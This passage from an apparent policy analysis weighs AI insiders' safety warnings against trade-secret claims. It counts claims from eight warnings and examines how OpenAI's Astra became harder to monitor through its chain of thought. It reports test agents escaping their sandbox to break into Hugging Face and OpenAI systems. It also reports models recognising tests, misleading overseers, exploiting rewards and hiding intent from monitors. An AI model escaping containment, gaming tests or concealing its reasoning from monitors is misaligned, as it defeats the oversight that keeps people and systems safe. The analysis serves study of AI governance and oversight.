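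The law asks only for high-level summaries. A statement that a model learned from licensed news articles would help a rival much less than the exact proportions and filters would. A company that wants to keep the summary secret therefore needs to explain what a rival could do with it, rather than just show that training data is valuable in general. But the ruling was preliminary, and xAI could still bring better evidence.

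The main secrets named in these four disputes are technology, training data and business plans. None is a skipped test, an overruled safety team or a broken promise. This is only modest evidence that companies don't regard such governance facts as trade secrets, because three of the disputes involved people accused of taking material for a competitor's benefit, and such people have little reason to take evidence of a skipped test. xAI's phrase "and more" could also cover almost anything. In the Li case, xAI listed harm to its reputation among its injuries, but it attributed that harm to the alleged theft and did not argue that the information was valuable because it was embarrassing.

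### Plans that lose their value

Some business facts can help a rival without teaching it anything about building a model. A rival that learns an unreleased model exists, and roughly what it can do, may move staff to a competing project. If it knows the launch date, it can time its own announcement or offer customers a discount just before they would have switched. If it learns which bank or hospital chain the company hopes to sign up, it can make an offer first.

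A competitor could learn from a company's compute allocation, meaning how it divides its chips between projects, which research its executives believe in, and perhaps that it will have too few chips to serve new customers. An insider might mention allocation to report that a safety team received half the computing power executives had promised it. A competitor would learn little about the company's plans from that fraction, but could learn a great deal from the full table it came from.

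Most of these facts lose their value quickly. A rival that learns a launch date four months ahead may have time to release its own model sooner. With only four days' notice, it can do little more than cut a price or schedule an announcement for the same morning. After the launch, the date is public and worth nothing. The name of a prospective customer loses most of its value once the customer signs a long contract.

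Technical secrets usually last longer, but they lose value too. Stolen weights are less useful to a rival once it has a better model of its own, or once anyone can download a comparable one. A recipe may stay valuable for years if nobody else finds it, then become worthless once another laboratory publishes it. Chip designs probably stay valuable for a few product generations, because companies reuse parts of them.

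An insider who waits until after a model launches can mention the launch date without helping a competitor. But waiting may defeat the purpose of the warning if the danger is that the company is about to release an untested model. The insider can then often say "before the next release" instead of giving the date. This still reveals that a release is coming, but a frontier developer's competitors would probably have assumed that already.

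### Inferring a plan from harmless facts

A rival can sometimes work out an undisclosed launch date. Suppose it expects a company to release a new model in the first 26 weeks of the year but has no idea which week. An insider then complains publicly that the safety testers received the model at the start of week 10 and had two weeks to test it, though the company had promised six.

The company is unlikely to release the model before the testing ends, so the rival can rule out weeks 1 to 11, which leaves 15. The rival then looks up the company's published safety reports, which show that the last three models came out within three weeks of the end of testing. That leaves weeks 12, 13 and 14. An events page shows that the company has hired a large hall for week 13. The rival can guess with some confidence that the launch is that week, though the hall could be for something else.

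The facts revealed the plan only in combination. The hall booking could have been for a recruitment fair, and the old safety reports covered models already on sale. The insider supplied the starting week, which connected the other facts to this model.

The complaint can leave out the week the testing started. "They promised six weeks and allowed two" describes the same failure, and a length of time is much harder to place on a calendar than a date. Leaving out the week doesn't hide the schedule completely, because the rival also knows when the complaint appeared. If it appeared in week 11 and described the testing as still under way, the rival could guess most of the remaining schedule.

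Inference of this kind gives companies a reasonable argument for caution, since an insider can't know which other facts a rival already has. But a company could make the same argument about almost any fact. Ding's lawyers argued the other side, comparing what he took to "a single puzzle piece out of a complex puzzle", Bloomberg Law reported. The jury convicted him anyway, but he had copied more than a thousand files, and each theft count covered a whole category of secrets. A short complaint about testing contains far fewer facts. A company that objected to it on these grounds ought to be able to name the other facts and the plan they would reveal, as in the launch example.

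## What have AI insiders' warnings contained?

How often safety warnings threaten trade secrets depends on what insiders disclose. A training recipe or a launch date would help a rival, but a complaint about testing usually would not. Eight public warnings, two from 2024 and six from 2026, give a rough idea of how often insiders disclose facts that would help a rival.

Each warning makes one or more claims, which the table below sorts by type. Five of the types are governance facts: a skipped or shortened test, overruled staff, a rushed launch, a broken commitment and missing resources. A security weakness is a gap that could let someone reach models, code or data without permission. Model behaviour or capability covers what a model does or could do, and technical method covers how a company builds or trains it. Claims too broad for these types, such as that a company cares too little about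 safety, go under "general judgement". This type is counted at most once per warning because authors tend to repeat such claims. The count leaves out proposals for reform and complaints about exit agreements.

This classification of the claims is the report's own, and another reader would probably sort a few differently. It is based largely on what news reports quoted or described, so it may miss other claims in an essay or letter.

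### Warnings from 2024

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and gave his reasons in posts on X. Fortune (2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for "quite some time". He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Lawfare reported that his team had also been "struggling for compute", meaning time on the company's chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed that the company had a lot more to do, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

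OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the team, later said the company broke this promise. In his remark about computing power, Leike described a shortage but didn't mention the promise, so the remark counts as a warning about missing resources rather than a broken commitment.

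Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, spoke to the New York Times in June 2024. His most specific claim was about a 2022 trial in India of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine, before GPT-4's release. He had heard that Microsoft began the trial without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied the claim but later acknowledged that the trial had gone ahead without the board's approval.

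Kokotajlo also said that he had told Altman the company should "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against risks. Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. In a statement on X the same day, Kokotajlo wrote that he had joined OpenAI expecting it to invest much more in safety research as its systems improved, and that it never did. A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI was proud of its safety record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk", but she did not address any of the specific claims.

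The table omits two other well-known warnings from 2024, and only their main claims are covered here. In July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o, then its newest model, into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In September, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods hundreds of the company's engineers could have stolen its most advanced models because security was weak. He also said that a new model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat, a finding OpenAI had already published.

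### Warnings from 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, warned in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises as well as from AI, according to *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (Intelligibberish, 2026). He added that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to "truly let our values govern our actions" (also reported in *The Safety Exodus*). Neither remark identifies anything Anthropic did.

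Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT and explained why in a New York Times essay that compared the company's mistakes to Facebook's. She was more concrete than Sharma, writing that advertising creates "potential for manipulating users in ways we don't have the tools to understand" (quoted in Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing*, 2026). OpenAI had already announced the advertising, so she didn't reveal any plans.

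In the most detailed of the eight warnings, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to gauge how advanced they were or to keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no security measures in response. The New York Times saw the messages and reported them in September, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints the opening of its article. A longer Chinese account of the same article, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), adds that staff had asked whether the software OpenAI used to manage everyday security had vulnerabilities.

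The employees' emails became news because of what happened some months later. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were working as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks by running software themselves. Some escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises the technical report that OpenAI published in August. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

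The technical report partly supports the employees. About two months before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the message board, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But the monitoring worked on 27 June, and the failure was in how people responded to the alarm. The emails complained mainly about monitoring, so it is not clear that doing what the two employees wanted would have prevented the break-in.

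OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, according to 凤凰网. He added that OpenAI was improving its practices but needed to move faster, and that it had slowed some of its AI development.

In October David Robinson, who had led the transparency work of OpenAI's safety team, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic. He wrote that his former colleagues were smart and hard-working, but that OpenAI was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes that passage and notes that Robinson cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) gives his broader argument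 that OpenAI's trial-and-error method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* summarises a November Axios report based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions at the two companies. Staff feared that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to use safely, and accused managers of putting the race with competitors ahead of safety. They also worried that models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, and can mislead the people who oversee the tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,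 has called for the industry to slow down. He also said that rapid development and safety do not necessarily conflict, and that Anthropic would not speed up training or release until it was confident enough in its models' safety.

The most recent of the eight is a letter from Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, to his former colleagues. He argued that the company can't lead other developers by example if it has alienated them, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*. He warned that continuing to build frontier models while being too adversarial towards competitors could, in some circumstances, make the whole field less safe. He also praised Anthropic's research and policy work. The letter criticises the company's strategy, and an outsider could have written most of it.

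### The count

The eight warnings contain 23 claims.

| Who | Claim | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities | Overruled staff |
| Leike | His team was short of computing power | Missing resources |
| Leike | Safety had come second to products | General judgement |
| Kokotajlo | Microsoft tried out an unreleased model without the safety board's approval | Skipped or shortened test |
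| Kokotajlo | He urged Altman to pivot to safety, and little changed | Overruled staff |
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI never made the investment in safety research that he expected | Missing resources |
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI was racing recklessly to be first | General judgement |
| Sharma | The world is in peril, and it is hard to act on one's values | General judgement |
| Hitzig | Advertising in ChatGPT could manipulate users in ways nobody can yet understand | Model behaviour or capability |
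| Hitzig | OpenAI was repeating Facebook's mistakes | General judgement |
| OpenAI employees | Monitoring during tests was too weak to gauge how advanced the models were | Skipped or shortened test |
| OpenAI employees | Monitoring during tests was too weak to keep the models secure | Security weakness |
| OpenAI employees | Executives hurried the tests to release the models on time | Rushed launch |
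| OpenAI employees | The company added no protection after the warning | Overruled staff |
| OpenAI employees | Software for managing everyday security might have holes | Security weakness |
| Robinson | OpenAI sprinted between launches without enough care | Rushed launch |
| Robinson | OpenAI failed to stop its AI from going rogue in tests | Model behaviour or capability |
| Robinson | Trial and error guarantees failures | General judgement |
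| Staff who spoke to Axios | Unreleased models were becoming too powerful to use safely | Model behaviour or capability |
| Staff who spoke to Axios | Models can recognise a test and behave differently | Model behaviour or capability |
| Staff who spoke to Axios | Models can mislead the people who oversee tests | Model behaviour or capability |
| Staff who spoke to Axios | Managers put the race ahead of safety | General judgement |
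| Zarkesh | Anthropic's hostility to rivals could make the field less safe | General judgement |

| Type | Claims |
|---|---|
| Skipped or shortened test | 2 |
| Overruled staff | 3 |
| Rushed launch | 2 |
| Broken commitment | 0 |
| Missing resources | 2 |
| Security weakness | 2 |
| Model behaviour or capability | 5 |
| Technical method | 0 |
| General judgement | 7 |

Of the 16 claims that are more than general judgements, nine are governance facts and none describes a technical method. Three of the 16 are hard to classify. Leike's disagreement with his leaders and Hitzig's fear about manipulation could both be general judgements. The employees' complaint that weak monitoring hid how advanced the models were might belong under security, since nobody skipped the test itself. Reclassifying all three would leave 14 claims, of which seven are governance facts and none describes a technical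 method.

The set is small and skewed towards OpenAI. Every governance fact in it concerns OpenAI or its partner Microsoft, and the two warnings that concern only Anthropic contain only general judgements. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear. The zero for broken commitments is partly an accident of selection, since Aschenbrenner's claim about the 20% promise would have counted as one.

A rival would have learned very little from these 23 claims. Kokotajlo's account of the trial in India revealed that a version of GPT-4 existed before its release, but GPT-4 had been on sale for more than a year when he spoke. The claim that unreleased models are very powerful means that OpenAI and Anthropic have better models than they sell, which any competitor would assume. The emails imply that a release was coming but give no date.

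Security weaknesses are different because a thief or a foreign government could exploit a detailed description even if a law-abiding competitor could not. In their published complaints, the employees did not say where any weakness was. A November 2026 Reuters report, which is outside the set, gave more detail; AsiaOne republished it as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people told Reuters that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. They also said that research documents had been on GitHub and Slack, two widely used outside services, where a determined intruder might find them.

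This is about as specific as any of the published warnings. It describes how OpenAI stored its technology but not the technology itself, though it might still have helped an intruder decide where to look. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that its main repository contains no model weights. One of the sources agreed that the company had since restricted access to sensitive work.

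### Warnings that nobody published

A count of published warnings can't show what employees are worried about, because some worries are riskier to publish than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 employees of AI companies have a concern about governance and 40 have one about a technical method. One in five of the first group goes public, but only one in twenty of the second group does, because they are more afraid of a lawsuit. Governance would then account for 12 of the 14 published warnings, or 86%, but only 60% of the concerns.

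There is good evidence that this filter exists. After the 2024 open letter on the right to warn, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI defended existing practice. He wrote that researchers had always been free to discuss the dangers of AI in public, with the support of company leaders and "just one red line", against sharing confidential information. He considered such disclosure potentially dangerous in itself, and thought the letter should have asked only for the freedom to discuss risk without confidential material. Employees who followed this rule would mostly offer general judgements in public, whatever they knew.

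Companies can also influence what researchers publish about risk in the ordinary course of their work. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who wanted to publish research on the dangers of advanced AI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had more and more influence over what was appropriate. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports this and Kokotajlo's estimate that 14 of about 30 people working on the safety of such systems had left within months. Kokotajlo had left by then himself and could not speak for all the others. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

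Warnings that employees wrote for their own bosses are one test of how much the filter matters. Someone who emails an executive about a dangerous training method has no need to hide the method, because the executive is entitled to know it. The two employees' emails are examples. Aschenbrenner also wrote an internal memo at OpenAI, arguing that the company needed to protect its model weights and algorithms much better against espionage, especially by China. He showed it to the board after a serious security incident, and says OpenAI later told him that the memo was the reason it fired him rather than just warning him. The complaints that Reuters described also went to OpenAI's leaders and board.

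As far as the public knows, all of these internal warnings were about monitoring, schedules and who could access what. This suggests that governance and security would be prominent in warnings even if nobody feared a lawsuit. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because employees and journalists chose what to make public. A source might have withheld a technical paragraph from one of the emails because they thought it too risky to share, or a reporter might have left it out because they thought readers wouldn't follow it.

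Three of the five claims about what models do came from people who spoke to Axios anonymously, as part of a group of more than 20. Perhaps people talk more about the technology when they feel safer. But Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, had already said under his own name in September that models increasingly detect when someone is watching them. He could say this without anonymity, probably because it describes a general problem that many laboratories study and reveals nobody's method.

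The zero for technical methods therefore means only that insiders have said a good deal without describing any. Insiders can still have technical worries, and at least one technical concern became public in September 2026, when The Information reported on the training of OpenAI's Astra model.

### Facts without context

Companies can object that governance facts can mislead without technical details. A skipped test may have been redundant because the model was nearly identical to one that had already passed, or because another test covered the same danger. A test that took six weeks last year might take one week now because software automates most of it. An outsider who hears only that a company skipped or shortened a test can't tell whether the company was reckless, and the company may be unable to explain its decision without revealing how its tests work.

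The objection is correct about the bare fact, but an insider doesn't choose which fact to report at random. Suppose a company skips ten tests in a year, nine of which were redundant. If a reader knew only that the company had skipped some test, the chance that it mattered would be 10%. Now suppose an insider has a 90% chance of complaining about the important test and a 10% chance of complaining about each redundant one. On average, that makes 0.9 complaints about the important test and 0.9 about the nine redundant ones, so any given complaint has a 50% chance of being about the test that mattered. This justifies asking the company questions, but not assuming the worst. The chance is lower if the insider has a grudge or doesn't understand the tests.

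An insider can usually supply much of the missing context without revealing core technical details. If a test was skipped, the insider could say which danger the test is meant to detect, whether any other test covers it, and whether the people who run the tests agreed to skip it. None of this explains how to build a model. Knowing how close the previous model came to failing would also help, but a competitor might learn something from that test result.

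The OpenAI emails contain some of this context. An executive could have defended lighter monitoring by arguing that the models were too weak to do harm, or that the testing environment was secure enough to hold them. According to the employees, the executives gave neither reason and cited the release schedule instead. That answer concerns governance, and it makes the complaint much stronger because it suggests that nobody had judged the extra monitoring unnecessary. But the public has only the employees' side and a few messages, and messages that the newspaper did not see may contain technical reasons.

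OpenAI's August report gave more context than the employees could have. It explained that the agents had turned a tool for storing software into their message board and used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. OpenAI also found that training may have encouraged the behaviour, since some models had earned rewards after exploiting their environment in ways their developers did not intend. OpenAI chose to publish these details, which are more technical than anything in the published emails. The employees had identified a real weakness months earlier without knowing any of them.

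Independent security researchers told the New York Times they had found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and others that would have exposed its code and users' chats. According to 凤凰网, a firm called Hacktron found one of the flaws with the help of an Anthropic model, and OpenAI first questioned the firm's methods, then paid it $6,500 for reporting the flaw. These findings make it more plausible that the employees were right to worry about security in general, but they reveal little about whether OpenAI was monitoring its tests properly.

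Platformer, which found the 2024 allegations thin, also complained that people who sign such letters fail to connect their fears to their companies' products and decisions, and have "surprisingly little to say about what safe development might actually look like". Much of this criticism was fair, and it still applies to some of the 2026 warnings. Seven of the 23 claims are general judgements, the only kind Sharma and Zarkesh made.

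Confidentiality agreements probably explain part of the vagueness, but at least one signatory had no details to give. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who had previously worked at Anthropic, wrote that he had nothing he wanted to warn about at either company when he signed. He wanted employees to have the right to warn in case they needed it.

Later warnings also came closer to what Platformer had asked for. Kokotajlo's claim about Microsoft turned out to be largely right. The 2026 emails connect a safety fear to a particular decision, and show what staff objected to, how executives answered and why. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that Robinson described what safe development might look like, asking for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". None of this required disclosing a trade secret. The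 details missing in 2024 were mostly of the same kind, such as who had decided what, when, and over whose objection.

The claims that staff made to Axios about the models are harder to support with details. To convince a sceptical expert that a particular model behaves well only when it recognises a test, an insider would need to describe the test, how the model behaved outside it and perhaps the training that caused the difference. The same description might be useful to a competitor.

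## What if the danger lies in the technology itself?

An insider can report a skipped test without explaining how the model works. That is much harder when the danger comes from the way the company built the model. On 1 September 2026, for example, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used a new technique in Astra, a model it was about to release. The technique improved the model's performance but meant Astra would reveal less of its thinking.

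The technique is called recurrent depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) attributes the news to an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". That description doesn't show whether the source worked at OpenAI or meant to warn anyone, so the leak may not have been an insider warning. But it is a clear case of overlap, because safety researchers learned about a danger and competitors learned about OpenAI's design from the same sentence.

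### Readable reasoning

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. To produce each token, it passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute for each token. On a hard problem, it therefore writes out intermediate steps and uses them as input for the tokens that follow. Researchers call these steps the model's chain of thought.

People can read the notes too, though companies mostly use a second AI model to check them for signs of misbehaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses the word "monitorability" for how well an overseer can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that the overseer can use the system's actions, outputs and other evidence. Written reasoning is valuable evidence because actions alone often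 don't show whether a bad result was deliberate or a mistake. Investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026).

Recurrent depth runs some of a model's layers several times, so the model does more calculation between one written token and the next. For example, a hypothetical 60-layer model that runs its middle 20 layers three times does 100 layers' worth of calculation per token without any added weights. A company can get better performance out of a smaller, cheaper model this way, but the model relies less on written notes. Kahn reports that OpenAI used the method in only part of Astra.

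Safety researchers had worried about such a change for some time. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called readable reasoning a unique but possibly fragile opportunity. It recommended that frontier developers consider how their decisions affect that readability, and asked them to evaluate and report how well their models' reasoning can be monitored. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the EU's code of practice turns this reporting into a filing to a regulator. Korbak and Balesni later joined OpenAI and are among the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026. All three deny wrongdoing.

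Ryan Greenblatt and Jakub Pachocki, who also co-wrote that paper, disagreed over Astra. Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model that could do little without writing out its reasoning.

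Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and he and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI nevertheless disputed The Information's report. OpenAI said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional. Astra therefore probably uses recurrent depth, but it is unclear how much of the drop in written reasoning comes from it.

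### What OpenAI published

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the leak. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the fall in monitorability among the most important facts about the launch. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the long safety document that came with the model, describes the decrease as "substantial". OpenAI's researchers could hardly have run all the tests in two days, so the leak probably didn't prompt the measurements, though it may have affected how prominently OpenAI presented them.

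In the main tests, Astra performed a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. The score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent ones it clears, so a monitor that caught 80% and cleared 90% would score 0.72. When the monitor saw only the written reasoning, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and less informative. The gap mostly closed when the reasoning was long, and monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol.

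OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. High controllability is a bad sign because readers have less reason to trust reasoning that a model can shape at will. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Tests by UK AISI also suggested that the length of task Astra can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

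OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged Astra to be better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, its monitor raised 34 serious flags about Astra and 73 about Sol. A model that is harder to monitor will attract fewer flags whether or not it behaves better, which weakens this evidence somewhat. But many of the serious flags concerned visible actions, such as deleting data without permission, and Astra's actions were easier to monitor than Sol's.

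Ordinary users could not have made most of these measurements. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning since its first reasoning model, mainly to protect that reasoning from pressure in training. OpenAI also has no plans to offer Astra with the reasoning switched off. Even Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra before release, had to leave out one comparison with Sol because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. The public therefore depends on OpenAI, and on the few testers it gives access, to learn that monitoring has become harder.

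### Four levels of detail

A warning about technology can include the effect, its measured size, the kind of cause or the exact method. The information about Astra came from different places.

| Level | What it means for Astra | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The model is harder to monitor than its predecessor | OpenAI, 3 September |
| Measured size | Controllability rose from 16.1% to 60.9%, for example | OpenAI, 3 September |
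| Kind of cause | Recurrent depth | Anonymous source, 1 September |
| Exact method | Which layers repeat, how often, and how OpenAI trained them | Unpublished |

Someone concerned with safety can learn from the effect alone that one safeguard has weakened and that the company may need others. A rival gains almost nothing from it beyond a sales argument.

The size of the change shows whether it is worth worrying about. OpenAI made this easier to judge in April 2026, when it released most of its monitorability tests and the code for computing the score (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). Researchers can run the same tests on other models, and a competitor that reads Astra's score learns nothing new about how to do the testing.

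A surprisingly large increase can still give a rival a hint. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long people take to answer questions that a model gets right half the time without written reasoning. For models such as GPT-5.5, that time was about three minutes, and it had doubled roughly every year since 2019. At that pace, a tenfold increase would take more than three years. A competitor that saw such a jump in one generation might conclude that OpenAI had found something new. However, the two estimates may not be comparable, and the jump doesn't reveal where to look.

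Knowing the kind of cause lets a reader concerned with safety connect the effect to existing research and ask whether other companies are doing the same thing. It also helps a rival more than knowing the size of the effect does. Researchers had already published designs for looped models (models with recurrent depth), but the leak suggested that OpenAI had found one good enough for its best model.

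A rival that knew OpenAI uses recurrent depth in Astra could skip some of its own experiments, as it could if it knew a winning training recipe. It would save less if it was already working on the idea, and The Information's *New Reasoning Strategies Sweep Through OpenAI, Other Developers* suggests that some rivals may have been. Even so, this fact is more plausibly a trade secret than any of the 23 claims in the eight public warnings, because a competitor could profit from knowing it and only the general idea was public, not its use in Astra.

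The exact method would most help a rival, who could skip the search for which layers to repeat and how many times. Few readers concerned with safety could do much with it. A specialist might reproduce the design and look for a way to keep its reasoning readable, but would also need a laboratory and a lot of computing power.

Pachocki's "factor of two" is more specific than naming the kind of cause but less specific than describing the exact method. It puts a bound on how far OpenAI has taken the technique without revealing which layers repeat. Such disclosure is useful, but he gave the ratio but not the two depths, so nobody outside the company could check it.

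### Did critics need the cause?

Knowing the effect and its size was enough for some purposes. A company deciding whether to rely on Astra's written reasoning to catch mistakes needs to know how often that works, but not why it works less often than before.

Some of the objections depended on the cause, however. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote before Pachocki's reply that, if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". A company adopts recurrent depth by choice, whereas a fall in monitorability might have been an accident. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. They could not have learned about the technique from OpenAI's test results.

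Forecasts also depend on the cause. Suppose a model can do 30 minutes of human work without written reasoning, ten times as much as the one before. If the jump came from a one-time change and the usual yearly doubling resumes, the figure will be one hour a year later. If the company extends the technique and gets another tenfold increase in that year, the figure will be five hours. The published effect and its size would be the same in both cases.

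A critic could have predicted the direction of the trend without knowing its cause. Controllability had gone from 1.7% to 16.1% to 60.9% over three models, an alarming rise. In December 2026 UK AISI reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. But such trends can change quickly. In March 2026, six months before Astra's release, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", although it warned that this might not last.

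The leaked cause could also have misled people. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and he gave three in his essay of 6 September. First, models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and training has to supervise those messages. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better early training makes them smarter even without writing out their reasoning. If these are the main causes, a critic who watched only for recurrent depth would be wrongly reassured by a model without it.

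OpenAI also wrote in the system card that it was "quite confident" architecture did not explain the rise in controllability. That statement doesn't cover the growth in what Astra can do without written reasoning, where one would expect recurrent depth to matter.

On 10 November, OpenAI returned to the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study that Pachocki co-wrote. According to the study, "some architectural changes" and lower perplexity improve reasoning without written text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word in a text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text that other models wrote can both increase controllability. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

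Critics soon used this information. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argued that almost any improvement in perplexity will make later models harder to monitor. draganover asked every frontier developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to the work they can do without written reasoning. That would reveal more than the size of a single effect, but a company could publish it without explaining how it lowered the perplexity.

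Outsiders can also study a cause once they know what it is. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the first systematic tests of whether looped models are harder to monitor. The researchers vary the number of loops in models that allow it, and compare other looped models with ordinary ones of similar size. They might have done this without the leak, since looped models were already public, but nobody could have tested a cause known only as "a new technique".

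The critics therefore needed to know what kind of cause was involved to argue about precedent and forecast later models, but none of these arguments relied on knowing the exact method. OpenAI's November study suggests that a company can discuss causes in general terms at a tolerable commercial cost. But competitors had already known about recurrent depth for two months, so the study is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would have lost by naming it first.

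### A mistake in training

Companies can also make a model's reasoning less trustworthy by accident. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a second model could read a reasoning model's chain of thought and catch it cheating on coding tasks. But when the researchers penalised "bad thoughts" in training, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model learned to hide its intent. OpenAI has since tried to avoid grading its models' reasoning.

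Suppose an insider discovers that a programming error gave the grading software access to the model's reasoning in 5% of training episodes. The effect is that the reasoning may be less trustworthy. The kind of cause is that the software graded text that should have been excluded. The exact method would be the grading code, the tasks and the rewards.

The effect is unusually hard to demonstrate in this case. If training has taught a model to write innocent-looking notes, a test that relies on those notes may miss the problem. The 5% figure measures how widespread the error was, not how much damage it did. The insider's best evidence is therefore the cause, and without it a warning would be only a suspicion.

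A rival would gain little from learning of this cause. The general lesson has been public since 2025, and knowing that another company made the mistake does not help anyone train a better model, provided the insider leaves out any failed attempts to fix it. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that it was "fairly confident" no significant direct grading of the reasoning had taken place. If a developer can say publicly that it avoided the error, it is hard to see how admitting the error would reveal a trade secret.

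### A dangerous-capability score

Effect and size matter more when the warning is about what a model can do. Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. This means it can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI published two scores for how well the model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 78.5% and 30.3% for Sol. Because Astra completely solved ExploitBench, that test can't measure how much further its abilities go.

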